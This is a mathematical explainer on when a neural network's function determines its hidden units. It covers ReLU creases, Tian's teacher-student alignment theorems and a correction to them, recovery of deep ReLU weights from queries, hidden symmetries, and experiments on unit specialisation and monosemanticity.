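The commutation argument compares a network with a transformed copy of itself. It doesn't rule out the possibility that a network with unrelated hidden units computes the same function. To rule that out, we need to know what we can infer about the hidden units from the function.

Consider a two-layer ReLU network,

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\max(0,\ w_j\cdot x + b_j).$$

Unit $j$ switches on where $w_j \cdot x + b_j = 0$. This boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, such as a line when there are two inputs. When $x$ crosses to the active side, the matrix of slopes of $f$ changes by $v_jw_j^\top$. If no other unit has the same boundary, the other units' slopes are constant near almost every point of it, so they cannot cancel this change. The output therefore has a crease along the boundary, and anyone who can evaluate $f$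 can find it.

In the example, as $t$ increases from $-3$ to 3 in the input $(t,2)$, the ReLU teacher's first output is $3\max(0,t)$, which has a crease at $t=0$, and its second output stays at 2. The rotated student's units switch on at $t=-2$ and $t=2$, so its outputs can have creases only at those two points, whatever its outgoing weights are.

A ReLU network that computes the same function as the teacher therefore needs at least one unit on each of the teacher's creases. The position of a crease determines the unit's weight vector and bias up to a common factor, and the size of the slope change determines the product of the unit's incoming and outgoing weights. A linear unit adds no crease, so the outputs of a linear layer determine only the units' combined slope.

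### Squared units can still rotate

A nonlinear function between the layers isn't enough to fix the basis. Suppose each hidden unit squares its sum and the single output adds up the results. If the matrix $W$ has the units' weight vectors as rows, the output is

$$\sum_j (w_j\cdot x)^2 = \lVert Wx\rVert^2 = x^\top W^\top W x.$$

If a network squares each hidden unit's input and sums the results, its output depends on the weights only through $W^\top W$, which doesn't change if we replace $W$ with $R_oW$ for any orthogonal matrix $R_o$. With the weight vectors of the 45-degree example, the teacher's hidden activity on the input $(1,2)$ is $(1,4)$ and the rotated student's is $(0.5,4.5)$. Both networks output 5, and their outputs match on every other input too.

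This is consistent with the result of Godfrey and colleagues that we cannot rotate a layer of squared units if the next layer must be able to recover each unit's activity. Here the next layer computes only the sum of the activities, which rotations preserve. The output has no creases, and its curvature is $2W^\top W$ at every input, so we cannot learn more about the individual units from extra data.

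A second output can remove this freedom. Suppose the teacher's outputs are $3x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$, and the student has two squared units. The student must produce $3x_1^2$ as a weighted sum of the two units' activities. If the units have independent weight vectors and both contribute, that sum also depends on $x_2$. Only one unit can therefore contribute, and it must respond to $x_1$ alone. By the same reasoning, the other must respond to $x_2$ alone. For a ReLU student, one output is enough here. The sum $\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$ has a crease along each axis, so a two-unit student must have one unit whose crease lies along each axis.

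### Tian's theorem step by step

Tian uses the same idea to show what a ReLU student looks like once training has stopped. His first theorem covers two-layer networks with unlimited data, where the student may have more units than the teacher. He assumes that the inputs fill an open region, so every input has a small ball of other inputs around it. He also assumes that each teacher unit's boundary crosses this region and that no two teacher units share a boundary.

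Tian calls a student unit $k$ an observer of teacher unit $j$ if $k$ is active on some part of $j$'s boundary inside the data region. By the theorem, if $j$ has an observer whose outgoing weight vector is not perpendicular to $j$'s, then at least one student unit aligns exactly with $j$. The aligned unit need not be the observer.

Tian assumes that the gradient of the first-layer weights is zero on every possible batch of examples. Swapping one example in a batch for another leaves the total at zero, so both must contribute the same amount. Since all examples contribute equally and their contributions in a batch add up to zero, the gradient is zero on every input.

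**An equation for each active unit.** Mark the teacher's quantities with a star, and write $h_j^*(x)$ and $h_k(x)$ for the activities of a teacher unit and a student unit. The gradient for the bias of student unit $k$ is zero when the unit is off. When it is on, the gradient is, up to sign, the product of the unit's outgoing weights and the output error, which must therefore vanish:

$$v_k\cdot\big(f^*(x)-f(x)\big) = \sum_j (v_k\cdot v_j^*)\,h_j^*(x) - \sum_{k'}(v_k\cdot v_{k'})\,h_{k'}(x) = 0.$$

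This holds at every input for which unit $k$ is active.

**Creases cannot cancel unless their boundaries coincide.** Because $k$ observes $j$, part of $j$'s boundary lies inside this region. Choose a point on that part that is not on any other boundary. Near this point, every unit with a different boundary is either off or linear, so it adds no crease. The sum is zero near this point and so has no crease either, which means the creases from all units with $j$'s boundary must cancel.

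Teacher unit $j$ contributes a crease of nonzero strength $v_k\cdot v_j^*$ at its boundary. No other teacher unit has this boundary, so none can cancel the crease, and at least one student unit must have the same boundary to reproduce it.

The observer condition is needed because gradients can be zero even when the student has learned nothing. If every student unit is off on every input, all the first-layer gradients are zero, but the student has no observers, so the theorem does not apply. With a single output, the condition on outgoing weights only requires both units' outgoing weights to be nonzero.

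The theorem describes points where training can stop, but training may not reach one. It also requires the gradient to be zero on every input, which is a strong condition. A student with at least as many units as the teacher can meet it by reproducing the labels, but noise in the labels would generally make this impossible.

### Where the proof fails for linear units

The first two steps also work for linear units. Their activities are $w\cdot x$, and they are always active, so the equation holds on the whole data region and reduces to one equation between vectors:

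$$\sum_j (v_k\cdot v_j^*)\,w_j^* = \sum_{k'}(v_k\cdot v_{k'})\,w_{k'}.$$

Linear units have no boundaries, so there is no place where we can isolate one unit's contribution, and the equation can hold without any alignment. For the first unit of the rotated linear student, it reads

$$6.36\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} - 0.71\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = 5\begin{pmatrix}0.71\\-0.71\end{pmatrix} + 4\begin{pmatrix}0.71\\0.71\end{pmatrix}.$$

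Both sides are about $(6.36,-0.71)$, although no student unit aligns with a teacher unit.

Linear and ReLU layers differ in whether their units are linearly independent. With two inputs and no biases, any three linear units are linearly dependent, so one of them is always a weighted sum of the others. ReLU units with different boundaries are independent however many there are, provided all the boundaries cross the data. The functions $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$ span only two dimensions, but if we apply a ReLU to each, the results span four. This is the mathematical basis for Tian's remark about deep linear models.

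### Surplus units

Several student units can share one teacher unit's boundary. If two copies face the same way, the output depends only on the sum of their outgoing weights, each multiplied by the length of its unit's incoming weight vector. When the student and teacher incoming vectors all have the same length, a teacher unit with outgoing weight 3 can be matched by student copies with weights 1 and 2, or 5 and $-2$. The individual outgoing weights can vary as long as this sum is unchanged, but both copies are still aligned with the teacher unit.

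Tian's second theorem concerns student units that match no teacher unit. The proof again considers the crease along such a unit's boundary, which the teacher's units cannot cancel. Suppose the network has $C$ outputs and the unaligned unit has $C$ student observers with linearly independent outgoing weights. Each observer gives one equation. Together, the equations imply that the outgoing weights of all units on that boundary, each multiplied by the length of its unit's incoming weight vector, sum to zero. If the unaligned unit is alone on its boundary, its outgoing weights are all zero.

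Tian concludes that unaligned units contribute nothing to the output, and gives this as one reason researchers can often prune units from trained networks without harm. But in a linear layer, every unit can be unaligned and the output can still depend on all of them, as in the rotated student.

### Finite data and small gradients

Real training uses a limited number of examples and rarely reaches a gradient of exactly zero. Tian's third theorem gives an approximate result for two-layer networks. Let $K$ be the number of hidden units in the teacher and student combined, $d$ the number of inputs, and $\kappa$ the fraction of the examples near a teacher unit's boundary for which the observer is active. If the number of original examples is of order

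$$\frac{K^{5/2}d^2}{\epsilon\,\kappa}$$

and the gradient signal at every student unit and every training example is no larger than

$$\frac{v_k\cdot v_j^*}{5K^{3/2}\sqrt d}\,\epsilon,$$

then some student unit is $\epsilon$-aligned with teacher unit $j$. The data must also be spread out, so that no thin band around a hyperplane contains too many examples, while the band around each teacher boundary contains enough.

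A crease can be detected only by comparing points on both sides of it, so Tian adds copies of each example, shifted slightly in both directions along every input axis. The proof uses an example close to teacher unit $j$'s boundary but farther from all the other boundaries. The other units then respond linearly across the shifted copies, so a crease at $j$'s boundary would produce a noticeable gradient on at least one copy. The number of examples, including the copies, grows as $d^3$.

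The gradient condition is strict. With 10 teacher units, 20 student units, 100 inputs, and outgoing weight vectors whose inner product is 1, a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.1$ requires a gradient signal below about 0.000012 on every example. The limit is looser for teacher units with larger outgoing weights. This suggests that students match those units first, although the gradient condition alone doesn't establish the order during training.

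If we know the teacher's boundaries in advance, we can shift the examples only across them. The number of original examples then grows as $d$ instead of $d^2$, and the factor $\sqrt d$ disappears from the gradient condition. This doesn't help us recover an unknown teacher, but it shows that the difficulty depends on how well the data probe the teacher's boundaries.

For deeper networks, Tian proves alignment only in the lowest hidden layer and leaves alignment in every layer to future work. In these networks, the effect of a first-layer unit on the output depends on which units above it are active, so the coefficients in the gradient equation change from one region of the input space to another. The proof has to treat the boundary pieces between these regions as extra hyperplanes. Both the number of these hyperplanes and the number of examples required can grow exponentially with depth.

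### Units that face the opposite way

The proof of Tian's first theorem establishes less than its wording suggests. Two ReLU units with weights $(w,b)$ and $(-w,-b)$ have the same boundary, but each is active where the other is off. They differ by a linear function,

$$\max(0,z) - \max(0,-z) = z,$$

so their creases are identical. The creases therefore show that a student unit lies on the teacher unit's boundary, but not on which side it is active. In the lemma about independent ReLUs, Tian excludes pairs of units whose weights are positive multiples of each other, but the lemma also needs to exclude negative multiples.

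A zero-error student can in fact have every unit reversed. Let the teacher have three units with outgoing weights of 1, zero biases, and the weight vectors

$$(1,\,0), \qquad (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad (-0.5,\,-0.87),$$

which point 120 degrees apart and add up to zero. If we reverse all three, the output changes by the sum of the three linear functions $w_j\cdot x$, which is zero. On the input $(1,0)$, the teacher's activities are 1, 0 and 0, and the reversed student's are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so both networks output 1. Each student unit has an overlap of $-1$ with the teacher unit on its boundary and 0.5 with the other two.

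These pairs pass Tian's alignment test, since it accepts opposite directions and all the biases are zero. If the teacher's biases are instead 0.1, 0.1 and $-0.2$, the reversed student still has zero error, but each pair's biases have opposite signs, so no pair passes the test exactly. The theorem is correct if alignment means a shared boundary.

For the teacher with zero biases, training is equally likely to produce either version if the inputs and the starting incoming weights are both symmetric about the origin. The teacher's output is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so reversing the starting weights produces a mirror image of the original training run, which ends with every unit reversed. The rotations of a linear layer were equally likely for a similar reason, but here there are only two versions instead of a continuous family.

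A set of units can be reversed in this way only if their functions $w_j\cdot x+b_j$, weighted by their outgoing weights, sum to zero. This is impossible if the units have linearly independent weight vectors and nonzero outgoing weights, as in the 45-degree example. Reversal is another function-preserving change, besides the addition, duplication and scaling listed earlier.

The conclusion about unaligned units needs a similar correction, because they contribute no creases to the output but can still contribute a linear function. For example, two surplus units on the same boundary can be active on opposite sides of it and have outgoing weights of 1 and $-1$. Their creases cancel, as Tian's second theorem requires, but together they add $z$ to the output.

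### ReLU units that behave linearly

A ReLU unit acts linearly on the data if it is active for every input. Tian's theorem excludes such teacher units by requiring each one's boundary to cross the data region. If every input in the 45-degree example satisfies $x_1 > x_2 > 0$, all four units of the two ReLU networks are always active, and the rotated student fits the labels perfectly, as it would with a linear hidden layer.

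Large biases have the same effect. If both inputs lie between $-10$ and 10, the rotated student's sums are at most about 14.1 in size. Adding a bias of 15 to each hidden unit keeps both units active on every input, and a bias on each output can remove the added constant. Any rotation of a linear teacher's hidden layer then gives a ReLU student with the same outputs on these data.

Such units can also help to reverse a single unit. Suppose the teacher computes $\max(0,x)$ and all inputs lie between $-5$ and 5. A student with two units and an output bias can compute

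$$\max(0,-x) + \max(0,\,x+5) - 5,$$

which equals $\max(0,x)$ on this range. One student unit is active exactly where the teacher's is off, and the other is always on.

A ReLU student with twice as many hidden units as a linear teacher can reproduce the teacher on all inputs without biases. It assigns two units to each of the teacher's hidden sums $z$ and uses $z = \max(0,z) - \max(0,-z)$. The teacher's hidden layer can be written in any basis, so the pairs can use any basis too. The student's units have creases, but these cancel within each pair, and the labels have no creases that could favour one basis. Whether the basis is fixed therefore depends on the function being learned and the data as well as the student's activation function.

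For two-layer networks, one can list all the zero-error solutions. Braun and colleagues credit Simsek and colleagues (2021) and Martinelli and colleagues (2023) with describing the complete set in teacher-student settings, but caution that the list may not cover every pair of equivalent networks in other settings.

### Recovering a deep network from its outputs

A deep ReLU network has units whose inputs have already passed through earlier ReLUs, so their boundaries are not flat. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that the bends in these boundaries reveal how the layers connect. Suppose a second-layer unit computes

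$$u(x) = \sum_i a_i\max(0,\ w_i\cdot x+b_i) + c$$

before its own ReLU. When $x$ crosses the boundary of first-layer unit $i$, the slope of $u$ changes by $a_iw_i$. The second-layer unit's boundary, where $u(x)=0$, bends at that crossing, and the size of the bend tells us the connection strength $a_i$. When two boundaries cross and only one of them bends, the unit whose boundary bends is in the later layer.

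Rolnick and Körding turned this into an algorithm that needs only the ability to choose inputs and read the outputs. It works in stages:

1. search along random lines for places where the slope of the output changes;
2. test nearby points and fit a hyperplane through each crease;
3. check whether the crease continues along the whole hyperplane, which identifies a first-layer unit;
4. follow the remaining creases to their bends to find the weights of later layers.

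The first three stages do not determine which side of each first-layer unit is active. The algorithm computes this from the effects on the next layer.

They proved that the method recovers the number of layers, their widths, and the weights and biases of every hidden layer, up to reordering and positive rescaling. The proof has two main conditions. Neighbouring regions must have different linear functions, so that every boundary is visible in the output, and the boundaries of every two connected units must intersect somewhere. Even then, the proof excludes a set of exceptional networks that has probability zero.

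In experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with two or more hidden layers, including ones trained on MNIST digits or on 1,000 random points with arbitrary labels. In networks with two hidden layers, they also recovered the second, though a small fraction of its weights sometimes remained unknown. The estimated weights were very accurate. The algorithm would fail at its first stage on a linear network, because the slope of the network's output never changes.

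Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, asked whether two networks with the same architecture can compute the same function if they differ by more than reordering and positive rescaling of their hidden units. For every architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output, they constructed a network for which these changes are the only ones that preserve the function. This proves that each such architecture has at least one network with this property, but not that all its networks do.

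Two later papers address the same question. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) gives sufficient conditions under which a deep network's function determines its parameters up to these two operations. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) analyses when this holds, using a representation of the network that the operations leave unchanged.

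None of these theorems can remove the freedom to rescale. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) notes more generally that every ReLU architecture has continuous families of equivalent parameters. The size of these families varies with the weights, so the architecture alone does not determine how much freedom a network has.

### Hidden symmetries

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term hidden symmetry for any function-preserving change other than reordering and positive rescaling. They prove that if every layer is at least as wide as the input, a randomly chosen network has a positive probability of having no hidden symmetries. This complements Phuong and Lampert's result but leaves some shapes unresolved, such as a network whose first hidden layer is wider than the input and whose second is narrower.

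Grigsby and colleagues describe four ways in which hidden symmetries can arise. In one, a unit in a later layer is off for every input and stays off when its weights change slightly. In another, a later ReLU outputs zero across a region where earlier units had created several slopes, so those units' parameters no longer affect the output there.

Two units in consecutive layers may also never be active together. For example, take the first-layer units $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,x-1)$, and the second-layer unit

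$$\max\big(0,\ 0.5 - \max(0,x) - a\max(0,x-1)\big).$$

The second-layer unit is active only for $x$ below 0.5, where $\max(0,x-1)$ is zero. The weight $a$ can therefore be any positive number without changing the function.

Finally, a layer's activity may lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. For example, if two hidden units always have the same activity, the input they send to a unit in the next layer depends only on the sum of its two connection weights, so the individual weights can change as long as their sum doesn't. Weights are similarly unconstrained along input directions that don't appear in the data.

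To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues generated 5,000 random networks for each of several architectures. For each network, they counted the independent ways in which small weight changes alter the function, and compared the count with a theoretical maximum. A network that reaches the maximum probably has no hidden symmetries. The table gives the percentage of networks that reached it, for architectures whose input and hidden layers all had the same width.

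| Number of weight matrices | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

So hidden symmetries are common in small deep networks, and become more common as depth increases. When the number of inputs stayed at 5 and only the hidden layers grew wider, the percentage fell slightly. The method tests the function at a finite number of random inputs and can miss some of the ways it changes, so the true percentages may be higher. The networks also had random weights, so the figures don't show how common hidden symmetries are after training.

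Most of these symmetries are much more limited than a change of basis in a linear layer. The weight $a$ in the example is completely undetermined, but both first-layer units keep their boundaries and their activity on every input.

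## Do trained ReLU networks specialise in practice?

Tian's theorems describe networks whose gradients have already vanished, so they do not show whether training from random weights reaches that state. In experiments, Goldt and colleagues concluded that ReLU students do not specialise, whereas Tian found student units that match the teacher's. Most of this apparent disagreement comes from their different criteria for a match.

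### Surplus units in sigmoidal students

Saad and Solla's sigmoidal student sits on a plateau where its units look alike, and then each unit moves towards one teacher unit. Goldt and colleagues reproduced this with four student units, four teacher units and 784 inputs. They then gave the student more units than the teacher, still with every outgoing weight fixed at 1. For small learning rates, the final error is approximately

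$$\epsilon \approx \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\pi}\left(L + \frac{M}{\sqrt3}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of teacher units and $L$ the number of surplus student units. A matched unit contributes $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$ to the bracket and a surplus unit contributes 1. A five-unit student of a two-unit teacher therefore has 3.6 times the error of a two-unit student. A surplus unit behaves as if it were learning from a teacher unit with zero weights, so it picks up label noise and contributes nothing useful.

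Surplus sigmoidal units cannot help represent a teacher unit that another student unit already matches. Two units with half the teacher's weight vector each would output $2g(z/2)$ instead of $g(z)$, which is about twice the correct output when $z$ is large.

### ReLU students that share a teacher unit

Goldt and colleagues trained a five-unit ReLU student on a two-unit ReLU teacher, with slightly noisy labels ($\sigma = 0.01$) and outgoing weights of 1. No student unit switched off, and all five ended with some overlap with a teacher unit. Sigmoidal students, in contrast, showed one-to-one matching. Goldt and colleagues attributed the difference to the fact that a larger number of ReLU units can easily re-express the sum of a smaller number.

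In *On-line learning dynamics of ReLU neural networks using statistical physics techniques*, Straat and Biehl (2019) worked out how the overlaps change during training in ReLU committees with very many inputs, noiseless labels and small learning rates. When student and teacher have two units each, the student first reaches a plateau where all four overlaps are about 0.52. The plateau is unstable, and each student unit then comes to match one teacher unit, as in a sigmoidal committee.

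They then gave the student a third unit. The table shows the final squared lengths of the student's weight vectors and the overlap between its second and third units. The teacher's vectors have length one.

| Student | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Overlap of units 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sigmoidal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The sigmoidal student switched off its second unit. In the ReLU student, the second and third units each became about half of the same teacher unit. This split does not increase the error, because the outputs of ReLU units whose weight vectors point in the same direction add up. Straat and Biehl point out that infinitely many such splits are possible. Once two such units are active for the same inputs, they receive identical updates, so training does not favour one split over another.

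If the teacher's weight vectors are linearly independent, sharing of this kind is the only way for a ReLU committee to reach zero error. Every student unit with nonzero weights bends the output upwards along its boundary. Upward bends cannot cancel, so each of these units must have the same boundary as a teacher unit. To reproduce the teacher's bend, the lengths of the student vectors that share a boundary must add up to the length of the teacher vector. Since $\max(0,z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12|z|$, the linear halves must also match, which requires the student vectors that share each boundary to sum to the teacher vector. Both conditions hold only if all the student vectors that share a boundary point in the same direction as the teacher vector.

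Every active unit in a perfect ReLU committee is therefore aligned with a teacher unit, even if it is only a fraction as long. Goldt and colleagues' five-unit student was not quite perfect because of the label noise. They found that its error grew with the learning rate, the noise variance and the number of surplus units, as in the other committees. If the error was also about as large as in a linear committee of five units, two student units sharing a teacher unit equally could lean only about 3 degrees to either side of it, and would pass Tian's alignment test with a tolerance of 0.1.

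### Matching in Tian's experiments

Tian trained both layers of his students on noiseless labels from teachers with 10 or 20 hidden units. The students were up to ten times as wide as the teachers. He counted a teacher unit as matched if its activity correlated above 0.95 with that of at least one student unit. Several student units could match the same teacher unit.

This criterion differs from the alignment test in his theorems. For ReLU units with zero biases and symmetric Gaussian inputs, a correlation of 0.95 allows an angle of roughly 15 to 19 degrees, depending on whether one subtracts the mean activity first. But a student unit that points the opposite way fails this criterion, even though it can pass the alignment test.

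Students with more units than their teacher matched more of the teacher's units. A student as wide as its teacher could have represented it perfectly, but got stuck even after long training. In wider students, the units that matched no teacher unit ended with small outgoing weights, as his theorem on unaligned units predicts.

Tian also varied the strength of the teacher units by making the outgoing weights of unit $j$ proportional to $1/j^p$. With $p = 1$ and 20 units, the strongest unit has 20 times the outgoing weight of the weakest. Students matched strong units quickly, but weak units could remain unmatched for a long time. A student can therefore have a fairly low error without matching all of the teacher's units.

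Tian found that student units matched teacher units at every layer of networks with four hidden layers, most clearly at the lowest. The teacher's layers had 50, 75, 100 and 125 units. He also trained students to imitate a convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. Wider students again matched more closely and were more accurate. However, he had first pruned the teacher to keep only its strong units, which students match most easily.

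The two sets of experiments compare as follows.

| | Goldt and colleagues | Tian |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher and student units | 2 and 5 | 10 or 20, with up to ten times as many in the student |
| Outgoing weights | fixed at 1 | trained |
| Label noise | small | none |
| Evidence of specialisation | one student unit for each teacher unit | at least one student unit for each teacher unit |
| ReLU result | all student units overlap with the teacher's | wider students match more teacher units |

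Label noise does not explain the difference, because Straat and Biehl found student units sharing teacher units even without noise. Their three-unit student matches both teacher units by Tian's criterion, but not one-to-one. The outgoing weights matter mainly for surplus units. If these weights can change, a unit that matches no teacher unit can lose its influence on the output while its incoming weights stay large. If they are fixed at 1, the unit has to shrink its incoming weights or share a teacher unit with another student unit.

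When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of a ReLU student, adding units did not change the final error, as in linear students. They again suggested that a lack of specialisation might explain this. The learning-rate argument for linear networks also explains the result, because gradient flow conserves the imbalance of each ReLU unit too. If all the weights start small, the effective learning rate does not depend on how many student units share a teacher unit, so adding units would not change the error even if every student unit were perfectly aligned with a teacher unit.

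### How specialisation depends on the amount of data

*Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* (Oostwal, Straat and Biehl, 2019) calculates the state in which a student typically settles after long, noisy training on a fixed dataset, whereas the experiments above follow a student through training. The student and teacher have the same number of units, all with weight vectors of the same length. The amount of data, $\alpha$, is the number of examples per weight divided by a temperature that measures the noise in training.

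| Hidden units | Number of units | Transition | Critical $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidal | 2 | gradual | 23.7 |
| Sigmoidal | 5 | abrupt | 46.6 |
| ReLU | 2 | gradual | 6.1 |
| ReLU | 10 | gradual | 6.2 |
| ReLU | very many | gradual | 6.28 |

Since $\alpha$ also depends on how one scales the activation function, the smaller values for ReLU do not mean that ReLU networks need less data. The type of transition is more informative. In a sigmoidal network with five units, a specialised state first appears at $\alpha = 44.3$ and becomes the preferred one at 46.6. A poorly performing state remains stable at every larger $\alpha$, so training can get stuck there however much data there is. In a ReLU network, the undifferentiated state becomes unstable at the transition.

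Two states replace it. In one, each student unit aligns with a teacher unit. In the other, each student unit points roughly opposite to one teacher unit and overlaps slightly with all the other teacher units. Oostwal and colleagues explain that the reversed unit still reproduces the crease, while the small overlaps of the other student units supply the missing linear function.

One way to build such a student is to reverse each of $K$ perpendicular teacher vectors and add $2/K$ times the sum of all of them. With ten units, each student unit has an overlap of $-0.8$ with one teacher unit and 0.2 with the other nine. The error formula of Oostwal and colleagues gives this student an error of about 0.008, compared with about 0.08 for a student whose units are perpendicular to one another and have an overlap of 0.1 with every teacher unit. As the number of units grows, the error of the reversed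 state approaches that of the aligned one.

Oostwal and colleagues checked the theory by simulating networks with 50 inputs and four hidden units. They started the students slightly closer to one state or the other, and both states persisted throughout the observed period. With ReLU units the two states had similar errors, while in sigmoidal networks the undifferentiated state had a much higher error than the specialised one. A ReLU student can therefore perform well even when few of its units point the same way as a teacher unit. The theory assumes that all student units behave alike, so it leaves out networks in which some groups of units specialise and others do not.

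### Starting weights and forgetting

Jarvis and colleagues argue that the starting weights matter more than the activation function. By choosing those weights, they trained a ReLU student that specialised and a sigmoidal student that did not, the reverse of the usual pattern.

To measure specialisation, they compute how evenly the student's activity is spread over its units. If unit $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the total, the entropy is

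$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy is 0.69 for two units with equal shares, 0.33 for shares of 90% and 10%, and 0 for a single active unit. Jarvis and colleagues calculate it for the squared lengths of the incoming weights, the sizes of the outgoing weights, and the products of the two.

The systematic comparison uses a teacher with one hidden unit and students with two. For both ReLU and sigmoidal units, specialisation depended most on the asymmetry between the student's two starting outgoing weights. If one weight starts much larger than the other, one unit tends to take over the task. The overall size of the starting weights also matters.

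Entropy does not measure alignment, since two perfectly aligned ReLU units that each contribute half have the maximum entropy. The experiments therefore show that starting weights influence how many units share a teacher unit, but they do not show that the activation function is unimportant for alignment.

The number of units that share a task affects what happens when the network learns another. Jarvis and colleagues trained sigmoidal students on one teacher and then on a second, using the same hidden layer for both tasks but separate outgoing weights. Students that specialised on the first task forgot it most when the two tasks were moderately similar, a pattern known as Maslow's hammer. When the tasks are very similar, the student can reuse the unit that learned the first task without much harm, and when they are very different, it can use a spare unit. When they are moderately similar,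 it reuses the first unit and changes it too much.

A student that did not specialise has no spare unit, so it forgets less as the tasks become more similar. A student that did specialise can show the same pattern if its outgoing weights for the second task start large and uneven, because it then reuses the occupied unit even though it has a free one.

Specialisation also affected elastic weight consolidation, a method that reduces forgetting by penalising changes to weights that were important for an earlier task. When the student had specialised during the first task, it learned the second with its spare unit and still performed well on the first, at penalty strengths of 0.01 and 0.0001. Without specialisation, both units were equally important to the first task, so a strong penalty prevented new learning and a weak one did not prevent forgetting.

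Outside the teacher-student setup, Jarvis and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses its input into a small random code, on images of simple three-dimensional scenes. They multiplied the starting weights of the encoder's earlier layers by a gain $g$ and those of its last layer by $1/g$. Networks with a gain of 0.3 were better at separating the factors behind the images into individual code units than networks with a gain of 2, and the two reconstructed the images about equally well. They describe this as preliminary support for their theory.

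### ReLU networks that learn like linear ones

On some tasks, the weight vectors of a ReLU network's hidden units all end up on a single line, whatever the teacher's weights are. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2024), in *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Like Linear Networks?*, proved this for two-layer networks with one output and no biases, under conditions on the data and the starting weights. The identity $\max(0,z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12|z|$ splits the output of such a network into a linear function and one with the same value at $x$ and $-x$. The only odd functions the network can represent, meaning functions that change sign when their input does, are therefore linear.

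Suppose the labels are an odd function of the input, $x$ and $-x$ are equally common in the training data, and the weights start small. Early in training, the hidden units' incoming weight vectors all line up along a single direction $r$. A unit with outgoing weight $v$ has an incoming vector close to $vr$, so the vector points along $r$ if $v$ is positive and along $-r$ if $v$ is negative. If the two groups of units are equally strong, their creases cancel and their sum is linear.

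From then on, the ReLU network follows the same course as a linear network, at half the speed and with weights $\sqrt2$ times as large. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the rescaled weights of the two networks differed by less than 1%. With squared error, the ReLU network ends at the best linear fit, even if the labels are nonlinear.

A linear teacher produces labels of this kind if it has ten hidden units with perpendicular weight vectors of equal length and one output that weights them equally. All the student's units then lie along the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, about 72 degrees from each of them. The ReLU teachers in the earlier experiments do not meet the conditions, because the $\tfrac12|z|$ part of each unit adds a component to their labels that is not odd. ReLU teachers whose weight vectors have the same sum also have the same linear part, so they differ only in this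 component.

Zhang and colleagues suggest adding biases or using asymmetric data to obtain nonlinear behaviour. They also warn against augmenting a dataset with a copy of each example that reverses the signs of both input and label. This makes the dataset symmetric, which can prevent a network without biases from learning a nonlinear task it might otherwise have learned.

The equivalence does not extend to deeper networks, which can represent some nonlinear odd functions. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found that deep ReLU networks closely resembled deep linear networks when the target was linear, the inputs were symmetric and the weights started small. The first and last weight matrices came close to rank one, as in deep linear networks, but those in between came close to rank two instead of one.

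### Clusters instead of teacher units

All the evidence on alignment so far depends on a teacher with hidden units. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) tested whether specialised units also develop when the data form clusters and the labels follow a different rule in each. They call a unit "monosemantic" if it responds mainly to one cluster, which is a form of selectivity.

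Their main experiment has 25 clusters and 60 inputs. The first 25 inputs indicate the cluster, because the mean of cluster $c$ is 1 in input $c$ and 0 in the other 24. The next 25 inputs determine the label, which in cluster $c$ is a quadratic, cubic, sine or hyperbolic tangent function of input $25+c$ alone, plus a little noise. The last 10 inputs are irrelevant. A network with one hidden layer of 4,096 units trains on 500,000 examples that are not marked with their cluster.

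Write $\mu_c$ for the mean of cluster $c$ and $v_c$ for the direction that determines its labels. The specialisation score of unit $j$ is

$$S_j = \max_c \frac{\sqrt{(w_j\cdot\mu_c)^2 + (w_j\cdot v_c)^2}}{\lVert w_j\rVert}.$$

A unit's score is the cosine of the angle between its weight vector and the nearest cluster's plane, which $\mu_c$ and $v_c$ span. Abedsoltan and colleagues call a unit specialised if this score is at least 0.9, so the angle can be up to about 26 degrees. The monosemanticity score is the unit's mean squared activity on its own cluster divided by the sum of its mean squared activities on all clusters. A unit that responds equally to all 25 clusters has a monosemanticity score of 0.04.

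They compared ReLU with three alternatives. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU. In ReGLU and SwiGLU, each unit computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. For these units, both weight vectors have to be close to the same cluster's plane. The analysis covers only active units, defined as the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance. A unit's importance is based on the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights.

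| Activation | Active units | Specialised, % of active | Mean monosemanticity score of specialised units | Over half of activity from own cluster, % of specialised | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7 | 0.65 | 65.7 | 0.054 |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7 | 0.44 | 45.7 | 0.023 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3 | 0.95 | 95.6 | 0.012 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7 | 0.67 | 71.8 | 0.005 |

In the ReLU network, about 610 units are specialised, and about 400 of these also respond mainly to their own cluster. That is roughly 10% of the active units, so most units meet neither criterion. Each cluster has 24 specialised units on average, so clusters generally have more than one. The percentages for the other activations are higher partly because those networks have far fewer active units. More specialisation does not go with lower error across activations, since GELU has the largest specialised share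 but only the third-lowest error.

A unit can be specialised by this measure without being monosemantic. If its weight vector points exactly along $v_c$ and its bias is zero, its specialisation score is 1. But input $25+c$ varies in the same way in every cluster, so the unit responds equally to all of them. To respond mainly to its own cluster, it also needs suitable weights on the inputs that identify clusters, or a suitable bias.

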